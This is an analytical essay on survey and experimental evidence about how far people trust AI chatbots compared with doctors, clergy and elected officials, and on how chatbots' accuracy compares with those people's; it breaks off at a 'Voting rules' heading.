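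Readers have good reason to take the label into account. A reader without medical training can't check most of what an answer says, but she knows that a professional has passed exams and can lose a licence for bad advice. A blind test removes this evidence and also favours whatever makes a text convincing. Participants told Sun and colleagues that the way information was presented affected their trust, and a wrong answer can be well presented. High blind ratings therefore show that people like the AI's answers, but only a separate test of accuracy can show whether the answers deserve those ratings.

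Doctors also examine patients, order tests, prescribe drugs and notice things that a patient would not think to type. Someone who says she trusts her doctor more may have all of this in mind, but none of it is present when people compare two written answers on a screen.

### Does asking a chatbot lower trust in doctors?

Patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis might be quicker to doubt their doctor's. Ding and Wang (*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, 2026) examined this in China. They interviewed 48 people who had used AI to interpret symptoms or seek health advice, then surveyed 546 people who, in the previous six months, had both done so and seen a health professional.

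Even these users trusted doctors most as a source of health information, at 3.82 on a five-point scale. Chatbots scored 3.66, slightly below government health agencies (3.80) and about the same as family and friends (3.63). Search engines scored 3.26.

Most of the people interviewed said AI had strengthened their trust in doctors or left it unchanged. One participant with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The doctor thought recent meals were a more likely cause, which matched the chatbot's answer, and the participant trusted the doctor more afterward. Others used a chatbot after an appointment to understand what a hurried doctor had told them. Some became less suspicious that the doctor was prescribing things they did not need.

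When a chatbot and a doctor disagree, a patient can instead lose trust in that doctor without losing trust in medicine. A chatbot told one participant that a radiating pain might be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which found nothing wrong. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The participant lost some trust in the first doctor but continued to seek diagnosis and treatment from doctors.

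The survey results are consistent with the interviews. People who said that AI's assessments tended to match their doctors' also tended to trust doctors more (a correlation of 0.44), as did people who said that AI helped them understand their doctors' reasoning (0.46). But some people may be trusting in general and rate both chatbots and doctors highly. Ding and Wang did not adjust for this or anything else, and the chatbot conversation and the appointment could be about different illnesses. The survey also left out people who don't use AI, so it can't show whether users trust doctors more or less than they would if they didn't use AI.

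We can expect a chatbot's agreement with a doctor to raise trust in the doctor, and its disagreement to lower it, because agreement is evidence that the doctor is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor and a chatbot are each right in 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. They will agree in 65% of cases. The doctor is right 98% of the time when they agree, but only 46% of the time when they disagree. A patient who understood this would trust the doctor much more after agreement and much less after disagreement, but her average trust across all cases would still be 80%.

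In this example, chatbots raise average trust in doctors only if they agree with doctors more often than patients expected, and lower it if they agree less often. A second opinion helps by showing the patient which diagnoses to question, but this depends on the chatbot reaching its answer independently. If a patient types in the doctor's diagnosis and asks whether it sounds right, the chatbot's agreement may be little evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

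Doctors often don't know that their patients are making this comparison. Many of the people Ding and Wang interviewed hid their use of AI, and one worried that his doctor would take it as a sign of distrust and treat him differently. Those who mentioned it generally reported a good response, including fuller explanations. One patient with gum disease, whose dentist had recommended pulling a tooth, had learned from a chatbot that irrigation might be an alternative. He asked the dentist to try it first, and the dentist agreed. If the chatbot had been wrong, asking would have given the dentist a chance to explain why.

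## Do people trust chatbots as much as clergy for spiritual and moral advice?

The most widely reported figures on clergy come from Barna Group, a company that studies religion in America, and Gloo, a technology company. They surveyed 1,514 American adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed. Agreement was higher among younger people, at 39% for Generation Z (roughly, adults under 30) and 44% for Millennials (roughly, ages 30 to 45), although Christianity Daily gives 40% for Millennials from the same survey.

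The wording probably raised these figures. Respondents said how far they agreed with a statement, and the 30% includes people who agreed only "somewhat". Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, so a choice between a pastor, AI, both equally and neither would have been better. Someone who trusts neither, such as an atheist, could also sincerely agree that a chatbot's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. That is unlikely to explain the answers of practising Christians, who agreed slightly more often than adults in general. They may be more used to AI. Barna found that 44% of them use it often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults, and in the British survey described earlier, regular users were the most likely to trust chatbots.

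Gloo sells technology to churches, including what it calls "values-aligned AI", so it benefits if pastors believe that their congregations are turning to chatbots. It announced the figures in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans’ Lives, New Research Reveals* (2026), but a single survey can't show change over time. Barna's margins of error, 2.0 points for adults and 2.8 for pastors, also look too small. Even random samples of these sizes would have margins of up to about 2.5 and 4.7 points at the usual 95% confidence level, and Barna filled quotas instead of sampling at random.

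Pew Research Center found a similar result with a better sample, although the headline was very different. In June 2025, it asked a randomly recruited panel of 5,023 American adults what role AI should play in various tasks, and 73% said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. At most 27%, then, would accept some role, close to the 30% in Barna's survey.

Many practising Christians who trust AI's advice also have doubts about it. In Barna's survey, 34% of practising Christians agreed that AI's advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, but 83% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture, so at least half of those who agreed must also have had this worry. Pastors were more sceptical. Among them, 12% said they would completely or somewhat trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, compared with 48% of practising Christians, and 94% worried about AI misinterpreting scripture.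 Only about a third of practising Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month.

Chatbots did better against clergy in Global Dialogues, the international survey of people who take part in online studies. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, the share of participants who trusted chatbots to act in their best interests was about 12 points higher than the share who trusted faith or community leaders, and the share who distrusted chatbots was about 13 points lower than the share who distrusted those leaders. The neutral shares must have been almost equal, so the lead does not come from people who had no opinion of clergy.

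But the question grouped priests and imams with secular community leaders, and participants had to rate them all together, including clergy of religions they don't follow. Barna similarly asked about "a pastor" rather than the respondent's own. Family doctors may have outranked chatbots partly because people think of their own doctor when asked. People might also answer more favourably if asked about a priest or rabbi they know.

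### Why religious people ask chatbots more often

Americans who pray and attend services more often also seek moral advice from chatbots more often, according to *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports two surveys, of 348 and 347 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Both surveys measured religious practice and advice-seeking on scales from 1 to 7. The correlation between them was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second. After adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.3 points more advice-seeking. The link is consistent but modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in advice-seeking.

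The main reason religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often seems to be that they seek more moral advice in general, which the researchers measured by asking about 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In a model that compared several explanations at once, this general habit accounted for about 70% of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots in the first survey, and about 45% in the second. Trusting chatbots as a moral authority accounted for roughly another fifth in each. Belief in objective moral truths explained almost none of the link, though the researchers had suspected that people who believe in such truths might care less about who states them.

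Zheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement other sources of moral advice rather than replace them. However, the questions about chatbots and the other 13 sources used the same scale, so people who tend to answer high on every question would produce some of the same pattern. The surveys also measured how often people ask for advice, which is poor evidence of trust.

### A chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

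In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in a *New York Times* column. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so that the model would not have seen Appiah's answers in training. They also gave it one of his replies as an example so that its writing style would be similar to his.

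The researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from AI in 27% of cases. The second read both answers, correctly labelled, and found the AI's answer more useful in 47% of cases. The third read the answers without labels and found the AI's more useful in 54%. Part of the rise from 27% to 47% may be because the groups were asked different questions: the first said whom they would rather ask, and the others said which answer was more useful. The second and third groups differed only in the labels, which made people less likely to favour the AI's answer, as in the experiments on health advice. When participants rated unlabelled answers on a seven-point scale, the difference between GPT-4 and Appiah was small enough to be due to chance.

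In four of the dilemmas, including one about moving beach gear that someone had left unattended, participants liked the AI less after reading its answer. The researchers note that these dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

In a smaller pilot study, four pastors and a rabbi sat on a panel of ethics experts who judged the advice. The 11 experts who chose between unlabelled answers preferred the AI's in 55.5% of cases, which could easily be chance with so few people. No clergy wrote any of the advice, so the study can't show how a chatbot compares with a pastor. Appiah and GPT-4 also had only a letter to go on, whereas a pastor may have known the person for years.

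Good writing may explain some of the AI's success. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024) found that American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above humans' on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. But the human answers came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the styles, but they acknowledge that participants still judged the writing along with the advice.

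### Calibration without an answer key

Whether trust matches reliability is harder to judge on moral questions, because there is no agreed list of right answers. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the ratings of two older ChatGPT models differed clearly from the average ratings of 940 people in 52 of 60 situations. But disagreement with the public doesn't show that an adviser is unreliable, since a preacher's job sometimes includes telling people that the majority is wrong.

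Some narrower questions do have answers. Christians disagree about whether to baptise infants, but anyone can look up what the Catholic Church teaches about it. A Catholic can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a chatbot states her church's teaching correctly.

In a 2025 test called IslamTrust, the best model was only 66.5% aligned with principles on which Sunni Muslims agree, according to *JaleesBench* (2026). Anyone who expected those models to give the Sunni position nearly every time trusted them too much. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports that some models, particularly open-source ones, have invented Qur'anic verses to justify rulings on inheritance. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that fabrication was much less common than missing citations and overconfident answers to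 disputed questions. Chatbots also often merged the views of different legal schools. Every sentence in such an answer may be true of some school, but a believer who follows one school can't tell which parts apply to her.

In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) tested 14 models on 120 scenarios, using different criteria for different kinds of question. Answers about the Trinity were expected to state the belief that Christians share, and answers about infant baptism to represent both Baptists and Catholics fairly. If a woman feels unsafe at home and her husband says the church requires her to stay, a good answer puts her safety first and directs her to help. Instructing the models on these distinctions raised their overall scores by about 4 points on average, and their scores for recognising when someone needs human help by 10.8 points.

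This test uses Protestant categories that class disputes about the sacraments as secondary, which Catholics do not accept. Chao adjusts the criteria for Catholic and Orthodox questions, so a chatbot's measured reliability depends partly on whose teaching the examiner uses. Other AI models scored the answers, and Chao calls for comparison with qualified human reviewers before anyone draws strong conclusions about which model is best.

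A chatbot can also be accurate about religion but rarely mention it. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) covers 27 models and 150 everyday ethical questions about topics such as grief, relationships and honesty. According to the summary in *JaleesBench*, the models mentioned religion less than people expected, particularly on practical personal problems. A believer who asks how to forgive her brother may get sensible advice that leaves out the religious considerations that matter most to her.

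We can test a chatbot's consistency without knowing the right answers. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no moral questions, and reverses its answer on a fifth of them when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. If those questions have right answers, one reply in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least a tenth of all its replies are wrong. A user who expects it to be right 95% of the time therefore trusts it too much. Consistency doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable, though, because it could give the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

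Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They told 20 models that a user had always belonged to one faith and now felt drawn to another, and asked for each model's thoughts. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic, and had another model rate each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Every model treated some faiths differently from others. On average, the models encouraged joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, while they encouraged leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them.

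Chatbots are not necessarily wrong to treat religions unequally, since some religions don't accept converts and some demand much more of their members. Disagreement between models is harder to justify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it, so a person asking the same question could be steered towards Buddhism by one chatbot and away from it by another.

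Researchers could also test the effects of advice by randomly assigning people with similar problems to a chatbot or a chaplain, then asking months later whether they regretted what they did. Two experiments with ChatGPT tested a narrower effect, its influence on moral judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* found that advice can influence people even when the chatbot contradicts itself, which suggests that people do not reliably notice when moral advice deserves little trust.

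### Standing and accountability

Religious authorities have objections to AI that better test scores would not resolve. Zheng and colleagues cite a Vatican warning against substituting artifacts for God and a warning from Pope Leo XIV against relying on AI as an oracle. They also describe an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash.

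Part of the objection is that chatbots lack religious standing. In Catholic teaching, only an ordained priest can absolve a sinner in confession, so the same words from a chatbot absolve nobody, even if it gets the doctrine right. The other part is that chatbots lack accountability. Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots* quotes Douglas Yeung, a social scientist at the research organisation RAND, who says that religious trust has always passed through clergy, texts and communities built on "centuries of wisdom and accountability". A minister who gives bad advice may have to face the person again on Sunday and, unlike a chatbot, has a position his church can remove him from.

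People may turn to chatbots for help that doesn't require an ordained source, such as understanding a passage or thinking through a doubt that they would find awkward to raise in church. Most pastors seem comfortable with this kind of use. Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that 60% of the pastors in Barna's survey wanted AI to explain the main interpretations of a disputed biblical passage without choosing one, and only 5% wanted it to refuse to answer.

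Among practising Christians, by contrast, only 26% preferred an explanation without a verdict. Another 26% wanted AI to say which interpretation is best or correct, and about 20% wanted only the most widely accepted one, so nearly half wanted a single answer. Since churches disagree about these passages, a single answer will often follow one tradition and contradict another. A reader who doesn't know which tradition the chatbot has followed can't tell whether her own church would agree.

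## Why do the surveys disagree?

AP-NORC found that 9% of Americans were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. Enock and Margetts found that 71% of their British participants trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about public services. The surveys differ in subject, country, wording and participants, so comparing them can't show which of these differences explain the gap. Comparisons within a single survey are more useful because most other things stay the same.

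Many of these comparisons come from a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, at least 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The table compares some of their results with others from earlier sections.

| What changes | Lower figure | Higher figure | Gap in points |
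|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers (KFF, US, health information) | Non-users 18% | Users 69% | 51 |
| Which answers count as trust (AP-NORC, US) | Very or extremely confident 9% | At least somewhat confident, up to 51% | Up to 42 |
| Subject (Enock and Margetts, UK) | Personal relationships 38% | Public services 71% | 33 |
| Type of economy (Gillespie and colleagues) | Advanced 39% | Emerging 57% | 18 |
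| Quality judged (Gillespie and colleagues) | Safe and ethical 52% | Able 65% | 13 |
| Name of the technology (Gillespie and colleagues) | "Generative AI" 44% | "AI" in general 45% | 1 |

### What pollsters ask and what they count

The 9% in the AP-NORC poll leaves out everyone who was only somewhat confident. Since 49% had little or no confidence, up to 42% gave an answer in between. Gillespie and colleagues counted anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" to trust AI, which gave 41% for the United States. If AP-NORC's figure also included people who were somewhat confident, it would be about half, much closer to that 41%.

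The result also depends on how neutral answers are counted. Across all 47 countries, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The University of Melbourne's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* states that more than half of people are unwilling to trust AI, which is true only if the neutral 19% count as unwilling. The same respondents were more positive on other questions, with 58% considering AI systems trustworthy and 72% giving their use at least moderate approval.

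Most people seem to trust AI's technical ability more than its safety and ethics, although the first section suggested that they might trust a chatbot's goodwill and doubt its accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues asked the same people about both, and ability scored higher in every country. In Egypt, 83% thought AI systems were accurate and helpful and 72% thought them safe and secure. In Finland, about half thought them helpful and a third thought them safe.

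The distinction between goodwill and accuracy probably explains little of the difference between 58% and 9%. If people generally rate AI's ability above its ethics, a question about acting in someone's best interests should get a lower figure than one about accuracy, but Global Dialogues got a much higher one. The comparison is imperfect because "safe and ethical" includes fairness to other people, and someone may think a chatbot serves her well while harming others.

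The effect of the technology's name is easier to isolate, because Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Trust was almost the same for generative AI and AI in general, slightly lower for hiring (42%) and higher for healthcare (52%). Respondents in the healthcare group read that doctors use the AI to inform their decisions, so some of the extra trust may be trust in doctors.

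Global Dialogues used the phrase "your chatbot", which was not one of these four descriptions. The phrase makes people think of a product they have chosen and probably like. It also makes little sense to someone who doesn't have a chatbot.

### Who answers

The gap between users and non-users is the largest in the table, so the share of users in a sample can greatly affect the result. Of the British participants, 93% had used a chatbot. If a sample with that share of users answered at KFF's rates, 65% would trust AI for health information, compared with about a third of American adults as a whole at the same rates. The surveys define a user differently, but the calculation shows how two surveys could differ by 30 points even if each group answered the same way in both.

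People who sign up for online studies may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to chatbots. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares responses to the same survey, run in late 2024, from 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 recruited by Ipsos. The Prolific sample could be misleading on some questions, even though the researchers had paid for Prolific's "representative" option. The survey was mostly about whether AI has a mind and deserves moral concern, so it doesn't show how far off Prolific's figures on trust might be.

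The Collective Intelligence Project has examined its own samples. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, compare the share of participants in each demographic group with that group's share of the world's population:

index = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring signs)

Suppose half the population is rural but only 20% of a sample is. The rural and urban shares are each off by 30 points, so the index is 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

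Over seven rounds, Global Dialogues' representativeness scores averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. For combinations of country, gender and age, the average was 0.34, while the best possible score with 1,000 participants is about 0.79. A survey with a low score can still have value. The World Values Survey, a large academic project that uses random samples, averaged only 0.20 because it covers fewer countries.

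Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups with too few participants, but the few people in those groups then have a large influence on the result. Hadfield and Konya estimate that after such weighting, the 1,050 people in the round that produced the 58% give about as precise a result as 233 randomly chosen people would. That roughly doubles the margin of error, from 3 points to 6. Chatbots would still be well ahead of elected officials.

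Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, as Hadfield and Konya acknowledge. A 60-year-old Nigerian woman who takes part in studies on Prolific probably uses chatbots more than most Nigerian women her age. Counting her answer ten times gives older Nigerian women their proper share of the sample, but her answer may still differ from what most of them would say.

### Where they live

Trust in AI ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. Morning Consult, a polling firm, found a similar pattern when it asked people whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The share who trusted it exceeded the share who distrusted it by 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but by only 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada.

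An international average therefore depends on which countries are in it. The 46% in the Melbourne study comes from 30 advanced economies and 17 emerging ones, but roughly 85% of the world's people live outside the advanced economies. If they all answered like people in the 17 emerging economies, the world average would be about 54%. That is much closer to the 58% in Global Dialogues, whose mix of continents was nearer to the world's. The 17 countries don't fully represent the others, but the mix of countries may explain much of the difference between the two surveys.

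Some of the gap between emerging and advanced economies may come from sampling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but other factors also affect who joins an online panel.

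In the Melbourne study, 80% of respondents in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. But Stanford HAI reports that in data on whole populations, AI use rises with national income. If both findings are right, surveys in poorer countries must be reaching an unusual group that uses AI more than the general population. Since AI users are more trusting, these surveys would exaggerate trust as well.

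Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because trust also varies among rich countries where almost everyone is online. About half of Singaporeans were willing to trust AI, compared with 28% of Japanese. Gillespie suggests that trust is higher in emerging economies partly because people there have more to gain from AI. An AI system that helps diagnose illness is more useful where doctors are scarce.

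### How the 58% changed in retelling

In the best-known result from Global Dialogues, 58% of respondents trusted chatbots and, separately, 28% trusted elected officials. Tech and Social Cohesion described this as "thirty percent more people" trusting chatbots, but the difference is 30 percentage points, and about twice as many people trusted chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reported that 58% trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives, which is a claim about how each person ranks the two. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) repeated the original percentages correctly but presented them as evidence that trust is "flowing away from institutions", which is a claim about change over time.

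The original percentages could come from populations with very different shares of people who trust a chatbot but not officials. The table shows the smallest and largest possible shares, and the share if trust in one were unrelated to trust in the other.

| Out of 100 people | Smallest | Unrelated | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust both | 28 | 16 | 0 |
| Trust only the chatbot | 30 | 42 | 58 |
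| Trust only officials | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Trust neither | 42 | 30 | 14 |

So between 30% and 58% trust the chatbot but not the officials. The share would reach 58% only if nobody trusted both. It is probably in the lower half of that range, since people who are trusting in general tend to trust both.

Even if we knew this share, we would not know how many people trust chatbots *more*, since someone who trusts neither may be neutral about chatbots but deeply distrust politicians. Based on the two totals alone, the share who trust chatbots more could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. The restated 58% could therefore be right, but only by coincidence. Comparing each participant's two answers in the project's public data would settle the question.

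The project also reports 50% for three rounds combined. If the 58% round was one of them, the other two must have averaged about 46%. A 12-point difference is too large to be chance in samples of this size, so either opinion moved a lot within a few months or the project calculated the 58% and 50% figures differently.

The 55% in the index comes from a comparison with AI companies, which about 34% trusted. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, gives 56.6% and 34.6% for the same comparison. The wording differs here too, with the project asking whether chatbots act in people's best interests but whether companies "do what is right". A company could fail that broader standard by mistreating its workers or using too much electricity, which may explain some of the 22-point gap.

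### Why people use what they say they don't trust

The gap between how many people use AI and how many trust it depends on how often someone must use it to be counted. In the Melbourne study, 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. But "regularly" included people who used it only every few months. Only 38% used it every week, fewer than the 46% willing to trust it.

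In the United States, some people may be taking up chatbots while others become more hostile to AI. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who do not trust AI at all also rose, from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. These could be entirely different people, since 49% and 36% add up to less than 100%. In Laughlin's survey, 48% of people aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all, about twice the rate among Millennials, and older people also use chatbots least.

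People who use AI without much trust may simply find it convenient. More than three-quarters of the people in the Melbourne study had seen or experienced AI saving time on dull or repetitive tasks. A tool doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth using when its mistakes do little harm. If a good draft of an email saves ten minutes and a bad one wastes two, asking for drafts saves time overall as long as more than one in six is good. Someone could therefore use a chatbot every day and truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't trust it.

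People's confidence that they can catch AI's mistakes may also encourage them to use it, more than actual checking does. In the Melbourne study, 55% agreed that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI's responses. Laughlin found that Americans were 16 points more likely to trust than distrust themselves to use AI responsibly, but 14 points more likely to distrust than trust AI companies. Yet 66% of employees had relied on AI's output without evaluating it, as the first section mentioned, and the University of Melbourne reports that 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only 20% of Americans thought it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

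Finally, people's opinion of "AI" may differ from their opinion of the chatbot they use. The term also covers faked videos, software that screens job applicants and technology that might take the respondent's job. In a Morning Consult survey, 36% of Americans said they do not trust AI at all, but only 7% said the same of Gemini. Another 8% did not trust Gemini much, 38% trusted it a lot or somewhat, and 47% had no opinion. People without an opinion account for a large part of the difference, since even those who have never used a chatbot answer general questions about AI. But about seven in ten of those with an opinion of Gemini trusted it.

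### Is trust moving from institutions to chatbots?

The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that its results may reflect "one of the most significant institutional trust transfers in recent history", but says it is too early to tell. A transfer would mean people lose trust in an institution and come to trust a chatbot instead. A survey that finds more people trust chatbots than officials can't show this, because the difference may have existed from the start.

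Repeated surveys show change, but not all in the same direction. In the United States and Ireland, trust in AI rose by a few points while trust in federal agencies or politicians fell. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The 2022 survey took place just before ChatGPT's release, so people probably had different products in mind than in 2024. Morning Consult found that net trust in ChatGPT rose between April 2025 and April 2026 in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives the change, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

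Even when trust in chatbots rises as trust in an institution falls, people haven't necessarily moved their trust from one to the other. If trust in the government fell from 50% to 40% while trust in chatbots rose from 30% to 40%, a tenth of the population could have switched. But it could also be that a tenth lost faith in the government after an election, and a different tenth discovered that chatbots are good at explaining tax forms. The repeated surveys here can't distinguish between these explanations, because the totals would be the same and each survey interviewed new people each time. The American figures fit the second explanation at least partly, since trust in federal agencies fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans after the presidency changed hands.

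The Melbourne study also contains some evidence against a transfer of trust from institutions to AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of confidence in the organisations that develop and use it and a belief that current laws make it safe. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people turned to AI because institutions had let them down. The questions were about how institutions handle AI, so someone could be confident about that and still despise politicians. But the result suggests that trust in institutions and trust in AI often go together.

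### A survey that would answer the question

A better survey would use random samples from each country, including people who have never used a chatbot, and report results for users and non-users separately. Online panels alone aren't enough where many people are offline. The United Nations Development Programme interviewed people mainly by telephone for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, in some cases dialling random numbers. Gallup is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question people easily understand in one country may confuse them in another, so the wording needs testing in each.

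Survey respondents who rate "the chatbot you use most" should also rate their own doctor and their own representative, on the same task and with the same answer choices. Pollsters should ask about accuracy and goodwill separately. For accuracy, they could ask how many of ten questions about a topic such as unemployment benefits each source would answer correctly, then compare the estimates with test results. They could measure comparative trust directly by asking which source respondents would believe if the chatbot and the benefits office disagreed. Randomly assigning people to rate "AI", "ChatGPT" or "your chatbot" would show how much the wording matters.

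Researchers would have to interview the same people again to detect a transfer of trust from officials to chatbots. The OECD already repeats the same core questions in its survey of trust in public institutions, and has added some about AI in the public sector. It would also need to ask about chatbots and return to the same respondents. Interviewing 1,000 people in a country would be enough to detect fairly small shifts. If 5% went from trusting only officials to trusting only a chatbot, the margin of error on that figure would be about 1.4 points. Researchers would also have to count the people who moved the other way, because some will change their answers between interviews for no particular reason.

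## How reliable are chatbots beside the people they are compared with?

Researchers have tested chatbots on medical cases, voting rules, current events and simple puzzles. The results help show whether trust in chatbots matches their reliability, but only some of the tests had people answer the same questions. In direct comparisons with doctors, AI has mostly outscored them. The main audits of chatbots' answers about elections and news did not test people, so we don't know how an election clerk or a reporter would have scored.

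### Doctors and AI on the same cases

The widest gap in accuracy comes from a study in *Science* that Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and check the result. The Korean news article *Better than doctors* (Park, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians got 22% right without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On more typical cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

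The 36% figure doesn't show how often hospitals get such cases right. Park cites the technology site TechCrunch, which objected that the physicians were internists or general practitioners, while a real hospital would give a case this hard to a specialist or a team. The cases were also simulations, so the physicians had no patient to examine. The typical cases are a fairer test of generalists, and on those the gap was 33 points instead of 47.

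MAI-DxO is also a special system that the public doesn't use, so we can't judge from its score whether someone who trusts ChatGPT with a stomach ache trusts it too much. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, some of which used the records of real emergency patients. In one case, it correctly identified a patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, as the likely cause of the illness. But Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating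 performance of a large language model*, points out that in the emergency test, the model gave a second opinion on written information. It did not make decisions in real time or manage anyone's care.

General-purpose models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, have also done well at final diagnosis in written cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a 2025 test of 21 such models on 29 standardised cases. The models received each case in stages, and all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. They did poorly at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms so far.

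That weakness matters for the public because most people consult a chatbot early. Someone with a new headache has no scan or blood test to describe, and she needs a sensible list of possible causes, including any dangerous one. A patient with a full set of results is closer to the stage where the models scored above 90%.

### A model alone and a person using it

All of these tests gave the AI a case written by a professional. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when ordinary people describe the problem themselves. The University of Oxford team gave 1,298 people short medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or waiting. Some used one of three chatbots, assigned at random, and the others used whatever source they liked.

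The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the people without them. Some users left out important details, and some received the right suggestion but didn't adopt it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a good model can produce such a poor result. Suppose users mention the important symptoms 70% of the time, the chatbot then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users accept that answer 60% of the time. If every other path leads to a wrong answer, users end up right in 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 40%, of cases. Perfect medical knowledge would raise this only to 42%. Asking better questions, so that users mentioned the important symptoms 90% of the time, would raise it from 40% to 51%.

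The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for details that patients forget to mention, so the size of the gap could be quite different today. The gap is still worth measuring because users' trust concerns how a chatbot performs in their own conversations, and a test of the model alone shows only what it can do with good information.

Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and ignore good advice. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people with similar complaints to a doctor or a chatbot and compare what they then did. The Oxford trial compared chatbots with other sources people use at home, so it doesn't show that people do better with a doctor, although doctors are trained to take a history from someone who doesn't know which details matter.

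### Voting rules

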